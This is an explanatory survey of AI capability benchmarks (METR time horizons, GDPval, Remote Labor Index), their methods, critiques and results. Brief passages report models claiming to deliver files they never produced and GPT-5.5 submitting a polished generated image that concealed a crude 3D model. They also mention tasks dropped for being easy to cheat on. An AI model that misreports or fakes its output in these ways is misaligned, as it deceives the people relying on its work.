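Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. In March 2025 the line implied that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). When they extended the line, it reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the paper, gives a doubling time of 207 days and horizons ranging from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

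METR updated the suite in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that it added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, and revised 53 others. This raised the total to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The additional long tasks made the results for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

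Since 2023 the horizon had doubled every 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 days on the old one. This raises the yearly growth from between four- and fivefold to almost sevenfold. Counting only models since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days on the new suite, down from 109 on the old one. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the oldest models' earlier results instead of running them on the new tasks.

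Progress since 2023 is faster than the long-run rate on both suites, so that finding does not depend on the new tasks. However, the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days is mostly due to them. When METR measured unchanged models again, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Another equally reasonable set of tasks could therefore give a doubling time that differs by a fifth or more.

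### Whose working time it is

METR leaves failed attempts out of its human task times, and nearly half of the human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed. Kwa says this is because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and estimated that taking failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

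The testers' lack of context, by contrast, tends to make the measured horizons longer. An employee who fixes a bug usually knows the code already, while METR's testers were seeing everything for the first time. When METR had contractors work on a few real problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents did about as well on these problems as their horizons predicted based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted based on the maintainers' times. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. For a firm that wants to know whether AI could replace its experienced programmers, the relevant horizon could be several times shorter than the published one.

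In version 1.1, METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the other 26. In March 2026, METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the best available figure, so a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take four hours or 64. The tasks with the highest estimates are disproportionately those that somebody overestimated, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

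### Witkin's case against the graph

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these faults leave almost nothing worth knowing. He counts about three successful attempts per task, many by the same people. METR found these people mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50–100 an hour plus bonuses. The bonus for speed went only to the fastest person on each task, so most people could earn more by working slowly. METR's recordings showed that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

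Witkin also objects to the tasks themselves. METR had rated them for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as having to manage a limited resource or a situation that changes during the work. On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He also raises the problem of contamination. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the original suite. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

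METR had not commented by the time the article came out, but Kwa's January note addresses several of the same points. He accepts that the horizons are imprecise and says he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. But he defends the slope of the trend. In METR's checks, adding random errors to the human times made little difference to the slope. He argues that an error that grew with task length would not change it much either, because the lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

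A rough calculation supports him on the long-run trend. Suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. A measured 10,000-fold rise in task length would then really be a 2,000-fold rise. That is 11 doublings instead of 13.3, so a measured doubling time of seven months would really be eight and a half. If the times for the longest tasks were 18 times too long, the worst case in METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, the doubling time would be about ten months, and progress would still be exponential and fast.

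ErnestScribbler found much the same with the actual data. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, while an error as large as the usual difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3. It was impossible to test whether stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks, which would make hard tasks look too short compared with easy ones and make the doubling time wrong. The rate since 2024 is also less certain than the long-run rate, because it depends heavily on long tasks, for which METR mostly has estimates. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

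Kwa and colleagues found that each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. The success rate on tasks of under an hour still rose by about 40 points over roughly two years in both the messier and the cleaner half, so messiness lowered success rates without slowing their improvement. But the average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while METR would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15, so the data can't show whether progress is as fast on work of that kind.

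To check for contamination, METR recalculated the horizons in a March 2026 note, excluding tasks whose text and solutions are public. Most models' results changed by only 5–10%. METR counts 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in version 1.1 as public in this sense, a smaller share than Witkin found to have public solutions, so the check addresses only part of his objection.

Witkin's criticisms are a good reason not to rely on any single horizon, but he goes too far when he tells readers, in the comments at Transformer, which published his article, that the graph should not change anyone's mind at all. Most of his criticisms apply to the models of 2023 as much as to those of 2025, and the reanalysis shows that the trend holds even with large errors in the human times.

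### "How to game the METR plot"

The forum post *How to game the METR plot*, from December 2025, is friendlier to METR and focuses on how few tasks decide the results. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. HCAST's documentation describes each task's topic, and most tasks of this length are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. An AI company could raise its model's horizon by training on more problems of those kinds. It could also do this unintentionally, since companies want their models to be good at such work anyway.

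A handful of tasks can lower a model's measured horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. There were only six such tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on those for safety reasons. The formula allows only a smooth decline in success as tasks get longer, so the curve ran below the model's real success rate on the shorter tasks and above it on the longer ones.

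The post also questions whether the horizon adds anything to an ordinary score. Its author used only each model's overall percentage of tasks passed, without regard to which tasks those were, assumed the same fixed slope for every model, and got the same exponential trend. The post suggests that the trend may therefore follow almost automatically from the choice of curve.

A METR employee replied in the comments that the choice of curve has little to do with the exponential trend, and got one from a straight-line fit as well. The trend appears because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter pointed out that, as a result, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 75% of the suite, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. Someone who saw only the raw scores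 might think that progress had nearly stopped.

The time horizon is largely the raw score in different units. The units are useful because they show how much human labour the extra tasks would have taken, but using them assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI in a regular way. Over the whole suite, the logarithm of human time accounts for 83% of the variation in average success rates. Without the one-to-30-second items, it accounts for only about half. One of METR's researchers replied that any correlation weakens when the range of lengths is narrower. That is true, but half is the more relevant figure for comparing models whose horizons are all in hours. Fithian (2026) later dropped the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

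One of the paper's authors largely agreed with the main complaint, replying that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of the list of reasons for caution. Version 1.1 came out the following month with more than twice as many long tasks.

### How far the analysis can move the numbers

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A term that penalised steep curves had made every curve slightly too flat and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. The correction shortened recent horizons by up to 20%. Later that month METR published its note on how much other choices affect the estimates, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon.

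| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| The same, if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better performance oddly gives a shorter 50% horizon. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula gives such failures almost no probability unless the curve is fairly flat. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks of more than 30 hours, which the model would presumably fail and which would lower the curve at that end. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve can be steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two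 hours. METR tried about ten other kinds of curve, and the reasonable ones lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, whose tasks are public. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed 0% to 50% of its attempts at four of those tasks, and Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at this kind of problem, so a few such tasks added almost five hours to its time horizon.

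To adjust for errors in the task lengths, METR added more random error, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. METR warns that this adjustment is very uncertain and that the real reduction in the horizon could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

None of these choices moved the horizon outside its confidence interval, but this is a weak test because the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR still thinks that task selection matters more than any choice in the analysis. Forecasts based on the trend are also uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable statistical models fit the version 1.1 data equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts.

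### The ceiling in May 2026

By spring 2026 most of the suite was too easy to measure the best models well. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* noted in April that Opus 4.6 passed 98% of attempts at the 82 tasks that take humans under four minutes, and 94% at tasks that take them between 16 minutes and about an hour. Those results barely help to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The post asked why METR did not simply pay for more long tasks.

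METR staff answered that money was only part of the difficulty. The incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years. Long tasks are also less like real work, because most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours involve other people and can't be turned into a self-contained exercise. METR and Epoch AI had worked together on a set of very long programming tasks, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished. Timing people on three attempts at each of 40 tasks of 40 hours would take 4,800 hours, almost twice the 2,529 hours of human work behind the original suite, and many of those attempts would fail.

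On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR noted on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, so the result on one task changes the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR stopped giving precise estimates for models above the limit. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

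## GDPval: office work judged against professionals' own work

METR scores its tasks with programs, but no program can reliably grade a legal memo or a sales presentation, so OpenAI asked professionals to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a broad suite of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's on the same task, without being told which is which. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), the starting point for choosing the tasks.

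### From nine sectors to 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, including manufacturing, finance, health care and government. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. Within each sector, they picked the five occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work was mostly digital. Retail trade had only four, so the total is 44 occupations. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

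An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks in the O\*NET catalogue were digital. OpenAI's model GPT-4o classified each task, and the researchers gave more weight to tasks that O\*NET rates as frequent, important or relevant. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the full list of occupations, which includes software developers, lawyers and accountants, but also less obviously digital ones such as registered nurses, pharmacists, concierges and police supervisors. GDPval covers only the part of those jobs that people do at a computer. A nursing task might ask for a written care plan, so a good score in nursing is not evidence that AI could look after a patient.

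Coverage of the digital part is also limited. The 220 tasks OpenAI has made public, five per occupation, touch on 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or 14%.

### How the experts wrote the tasks

OpenAI recruited people with at least four years in their occupation and a record of promotion and management. They averaged 14 years of experience. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of them contributed tasks to the full set. The human baseline is therefore the work of unusually successful professionals.

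Each expert based tasks on work they had done. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The expert who wrote the request also produced the human deliverable. This probably favours the human side, because the person who wrote a request knows best what it means.

Every task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that another professional could complete it with the materials provided. A third reviewer worked with the task's writer until it was good enough. OpenAI's models also flagged possible problems, such as a task that seemed to need only five minutes, but the experts could override these flags.

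The experts reported how long their tasks take, and reviewers checked the figures. The average is about seven hours according to the paper's main text, though one of its tables gives 9.5 hours for the public tasks. A few very long tasks raise the average. Half of the public tasks take five hours or less, and the longest takes 100.

### One task from prompt to verdict

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the public tasks for audio and video technicians. The test-taker acts as a touring band's sound technician and has to draw a stage plot, a one-page diagram that shows each venue's crew how to set up the stage.

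The band has five musicians. The two main singers hear themselves through earpieces but also want their voices in the monitors, the loudspeakers on the floor in front of them. The drummer sings too, without an earpiece, and needs a monitor at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own DI box, a device that connects an instrument to the sound system. The page must be a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for all the equipment, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. The monitors must be numbered anticlockwise from stage right. Stage right means the performers' right, which is on the left of this page, so the numbering is easy to get backwards.

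The technician who wrote the task has made one such PDF, and the model makes another from the same prompt. A different expert from the same occupation then gets the prompt and the two unlabeled PDFs, decides which is better or whether they are equally good, and writes down the reasons. Some of the judgment is factual, such as whether the accordion has its DI box, and some is a matter of taste, such as whether a stagehand in a hurry would find the page easy to read.

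For the first results, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks and had three people grade every attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model would take roughly 2,000 hours of expert time if graders made the comparisons one at a time. In practice, they could rank several deliverables together.

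The grading was not perfectly blind because the researchers removed model names from the files but left the contents unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### What a rate of 50% means

The win-or-tie rate counts a tie as a success for the AI. If graders never call a tie, a rate of 50% means that the AI's work is as good as one professional's deliverable, because graders pick each version half the time. Ties raise the rate that indicates parity. If graders call a tie 20% of the time and split the rest evenly, the AI gets 40% wins and 20% ties, so parity is at 60%.

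A rate of 50% does not mean AI could do half of the work. One model could get 50% by beating the professional on half the tasks and failing completely on the rest, and another by matching the professional on every task. An employer could hand over far more work to the second model.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how serious a sample of GPT-5's losses were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could have used the work although the human version was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred the AI's version.

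About 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost between half and two-thirds of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures made up a little under 2% of everything it produced. An employer might well care more about these failures than about the win-or-tie rate.

### From 47.6% to 84.9%

In September 2025 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. Models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, much as in METR's data. The strongest models were close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did badly in some other sectors.

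Patwardhan and colleagues found that the scores of OpenAI's leading models had risen roughly in a straight line, which can happen when a broad suite contains tasks of many different difficulties. At the rate of improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, about 1.8 percentage points a month, OpenAI's best model would have reached around 50% by February 2026. The top score that month was instead 74%, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro with 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). The standard GPT-5.2 scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. Both models were clearly past parity with the professionals, even allowing for the ties.

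By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to results OpenAI published with the model. GPT-5.4 had scored 83.0%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for its main autumn release, reports several other tests of professional work but no GDPval score.

Some of the rise may come from training aimed at this kind of task. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had given an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether the model would do better on GDPval, and it did. Such training is legitimate if the skill carries over to real office work, but GDPval alone can't show whether it does. The prompts and reference files for the public tasks have also been online since September 2025, so later models may have seen them in training.

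### How far graders agree

Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. The agreement between verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ is 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|, averaged over all pairs, so a tie and a win count as half an agreement. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so the experts had standards in common but often differed.

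Disagreement between graders limits how high a score can go. Suppose there are no ties and graders pick the worse deliverable at random a fraction *e* of the time. Two graders then agree with probability 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*), which equals 71% when *e* is about 18%. A model whose work was better on every task would score only 82%. The calculation is rough, because ties raise the ceiling and the 71% comes from 2025 models, but it suggests that scores in the eighties may already be close to the maximum. In the April results, the costlier GPT-5.5 Pro got 82.3%, slightly less than the standard version, as one might expect near saturation. Brand and Burnham also call the ceiling unclear, since on some tasks there may be little room to improve on the human's work.

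OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to predict the experts' verdicts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters of the experts' margin. It agreed least with experts on the stronger OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own writing. It also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for example because they need internet access or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI released the grader for outsiders to use as a cheap substitute for expert grading, but recommends human experts for results that matter.

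### What file formats did to the scores

Claude Opus 4.1 came first largely because its documents looked better. It beat the other models on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text and followed instructions and calculated more accurately. Experts rejected GPT-5's work mainly for its formatting. They rejected work by Claude, Gemini and Grok more often for not following instructions, and Gemini and Grok often wrote that they would provide a file and then didn't.

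The comparison between formats has two weaknesses. Jobs that produce plain text differ from jobs that produce slides in other ways, so the format may not have caused the difference in results. The researchers also ran Claude through its ordinary web app so that it could use a new file-creation feature, while they gave OpenAI's models a different set of tools.

A separate experiment with GPT-5 is better evidence that appearance matters, because the model and its professional knowledge stayed the same. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5, in a general prompt, to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points.

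### Cost and speed

OpenAI's announcement put models at roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts on these tasks. That compares only the model's running time and fees with the expert's hours and wages. Somebody still has to check the work, and Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what happens to the savings when an expert does so. In their simplest case, the expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

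*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's running time, *R* is the time to review its work, *w* is its win rate and *H* is the time the expert needs alone. On the public tasks *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times faster than working without AI.

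| Model | Win rate | Speed without checking | Speed with one try and a check | Cost saving with one try and a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.18× |

Using GPT-4o would have slowed the expert down, because so much of its work needed redoing. Trying the model first saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28% with GPT-5's running time. If the expert keeps asking GPT-5 for new versions until one is good enough, the work goes 1.39 times faster and costs 1.63 times less.

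At a win rate of 84.9%, with everything else unchanged, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 2.3 times. A model that always won would give a speed-up of only 3.6 times, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking its work. On these assumptions, further savings have to come mainly from checking faster or from trusting the model enough to check less.

The estimates leave out some things that would favour AI. People's work also needs checking and is sometimes bad. An expert who rejects the AI's first version can usually explain what was wrong and get a better second one. The formula also treats every loss as work to redo from scratch, though experts called many of GPT-5's losses acceptable. But the estimates also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and in law or medicine one such mistake could cancel the savings from hundreds of good deliverables.

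### GDPval-AA, with AI judges

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the 220 public tasks, called GDPval-AA, without human graders. In the first version, one AI judge (Google's Gemini 3 Pro) compared the work of two models at a time. These comparisons did not include professionals' work, so they could not produce a win-or-tie rate against professionals.

It instead gives each model a rating, like those of chess players. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points means that the judge should prefer the higher-rated model's work about 64% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1. Every model works in the same scaffold, with a command line and web search, and has up to 250 turns to finish. For each comparison, the company draws one of three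 judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. This should reduce the effect of any one judge's preference for models from its own family, though all three may favor the way AI models write.

In version 2, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000, and GPT-5.5 scored 1531. On the usual chess scale, a 531-point lead means winning about 95% of the time. OpenAI's human graders gave the same model a lower win rate, 84.9%, even counting ties. The AI judges may favor AI work more than people do, or small errors may add up when a rating depends on many comparisons between models. In either case, the gap between a model's rating and 1000 is a poor guide to how professionals would judge its work. Version 2.1 instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, at 1600, so its ratings are no longer relative to human performance.

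In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the models' true order could easily be different.

GPT-6 Astra's results show how far these ratings can differ from other measures. It scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Yet it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' overall index and gained about 90 points on AA-Briefcase, a test of much longer office projects. Astra may have scored lower on GDPval-AA because it stopped polishing its work sooner. It used 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for two of Anthropic's models. On AA-Briefcase, too, its presentation got worse, although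 its analysis improved. Artificial Analysis has since dropped GDPval-AA from its overall index, where it was the most heavily weighted test in June, and now reports it separately.

### Clean tasks and messy offices

Brand and Burnham think that progress on GDPval will correlate with real usefulness, but that even a very high score would not mean AI could take over whole jobs, mainly because the tasks are too tidy. The prompt contains or points to everything the test-taker needs, and half of the public tasks come with one reference file or none. An office worker has to find the right file among hundreds, some out of date, and often has to work out what the boss wants. OpenAI also left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, specialised company software or talking to other people.

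Experts rated 89% of GDPval's prompts as well specified, meaning that they were about as clear and detailed as instructions at work should be. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested vaguer instructions by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. They ran this test only on GPT-5 and an early version of the task set, so the size of the drop may not apply to current models.

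Each model also gets one attempt, with no chance to ask a question or respond to feedback. This makes GDPval a poor test of whether AI could replace someone whose job involves repeated exchanges with a client. The single attempt probably understates how useful the models are as assistants, though, because a professional can send a draft back for changes.

The passage of time is a smaller problem. More than half of the tasks involve research on the live web, and two already relied on pages no longer available. About 5% are set at a time that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it had yet to happen, and a model that can look up what happened has an easier job than the expert had. Even if hindsight turned every such task from a loss into a win, it would add only about five points, far less than the rise since 2025.

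Brand and Burnham are less sure what the graders reward. OpenAI has published little about how it gets experts to judge work as a paying customer would, and GPT-5's gain from the formatting prompt makes it reasonable to worry that they reward superficial qualities instead. If models saturate GDPval, Brand and Burnham expect office work to change as programming has, with people spending less time producing documents and more time delegating and checking. They do not expect the jobs to disappear. In the month when GPT-5.2 Pro stood at 74% on GDPval, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects averaging 29 hours, was 4%.

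## The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects a client would accept

Most of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) are jobs that a client had already paid a freelancer to do, whereas OpenAI's experts wrote the GDPval tasks specially for the test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, built the suite with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how often an AI agent can do a whole project alone, from the client's brief to the finished files. Their main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Scale AI says freelance work was a practical choice because each project is self-contained and comes with a brief, a price and a deliverable.

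### Where the projects came from

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, sorts its work into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues removed the categories that didn't suit a standard test and advertised for freelancers in the rest. They recruited 358 people, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects and removed more than half after checking for completeness, quality and private information. The final set also includes 33 pieces of digital work that the team found online and used with the makers' permission. Ten of the 240 projects are public, and the team keeps the rest private so that models can't train on them.

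The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few very large projects raise both averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200, while the longest project took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500. METR timed the work on its software tasks, but these freelancers reported their own hours, and 16% of projects have no reported hours. Brand and Burnham find the hours somewhat believable because they correlate well with pay. However, some of the prices are the freelancer's later estimate of a fair fee, and if freelancers based those estimates on their reported hours, the two would correlate even if the hours were wrong.

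### Why so much of it is pictures and sound

Evaluators must be able to open every deliverable in a web browser, which rules out desktop and mobile apps. They must also be able to judge it immediately, which rules out work such as search-engine optimisation, where results take months. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need a team or a conversation with the client, and they excluded most legal work for privacy reasons. The remaining projects cover 23 of the 64 categories, and the largest of these include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture.

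The Remote Labor Index left out content writing and related categories for a different reason. AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little. That makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the score. If writing made up a fifth of the market and AI could do 60% of it, including it in proportion would raise the score from 2.5% to 14%.

According to the paper, RLI is much closer to the real mix of freelance work than earlier suites, which concentrate on software, research and writing. This comparison counts Upwork's categories, so a rare kind of work counts as much as a common one. According to an appendix, software makes up a larger share of the actual jobs on Upwork than of its categories. The automation rate therefore doesn't estimate how much of Upwork's business AI could take over.

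### Redesigning a flat

One of the public projects is for an interior designer. The client supplies a scanned official floor plan of a flat, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. The designer must propose three bathroom designs, with at least three realistic images of each, including one from above, and hand over the 3D models. The client also wants six furniture layouts. The designer picks one as final and adds plans for its lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The client also wants a clean digital tracing of the original floor plan. That plan is in metres, but the furniture layouts must give dimensions in feet and inches. The freelancer reported 22 hours of work, and the project was the most expensive of the ten public ones.

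The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) shows how three newer models handled this project. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape that did not match the picture. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 did better, and Fable 5 had the most accurate plan and the most detailed model. CAIS still thinks a client would not accept Fable 5's version as finished work.

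### How evaluators reach a verdict

An evaluator reads the brief, looks through the freelancer's files to see what a successful result looks like, and then examines the AI's files. There are three possible verdicts:

1. The AI's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
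3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall than the freelancer's.

Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority verdict decides. The second and third possible verdicts count as successes. Evaluators judge as a "reasonable client" would, to keep personal taste out of the decision. If the freelancer left out something minor, they should forgive the AI for a similar omission. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics first, but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

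None of the verdicts quite fits work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but a client would still accept. Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which files came from the AI. Their training also covers typical AI faults, such as unreadable text inside images. Both help them catch real defects but may also make them harsher on AI work.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliable grading because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. The team's other checks are more informative. At launch they re-examined every success, and two team members regraded 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no wrongly rejected work. But a sample that small could miss a false-rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at launch.

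Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer and agreement to fall as the flaws get subtler. In the July results, for example, Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but CAIS found flaws in the prongs that hold the stone when it examined them.

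CAIS also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge that opens the files in real applications. CAIS set the judge's pass mark so that four earlier models got a combined rate of about 3%, in line with the human verdicts. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It did rank the models in nearly the right order. Catching a fake like GPT-5.5's bathroom picture requires opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry, and AI agents are still weak at operating the software needed to do that.

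### A relative score for work below the bar

Each model has only a handful of successes, so the automation rate can't show whether failed work is getting closer to acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also compare pairs of AI deliverables for the same project. Evaluators choose the one closer to what a client would accept or, if both are acceptable, the one with the higher overall quality. The results give each model an Elo score, a chess-style rating like those in GDPval-AA, with the human professionals' score fixed at 1,000.

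At launch, Elo scores ranged from 411 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, an agent from Butterfly Effect. Their automation rates were 0.8% and 2.5%, or two successful projects and six, a difference that could easily be luck. The 98-point Elo gap means that evaluators should prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time, and it also reflects many projects that both agents failed. These comparisons are harder to judge, however, and evaluators gave the same answer only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, though they seldom chose opposite winners.

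### Why the work failed

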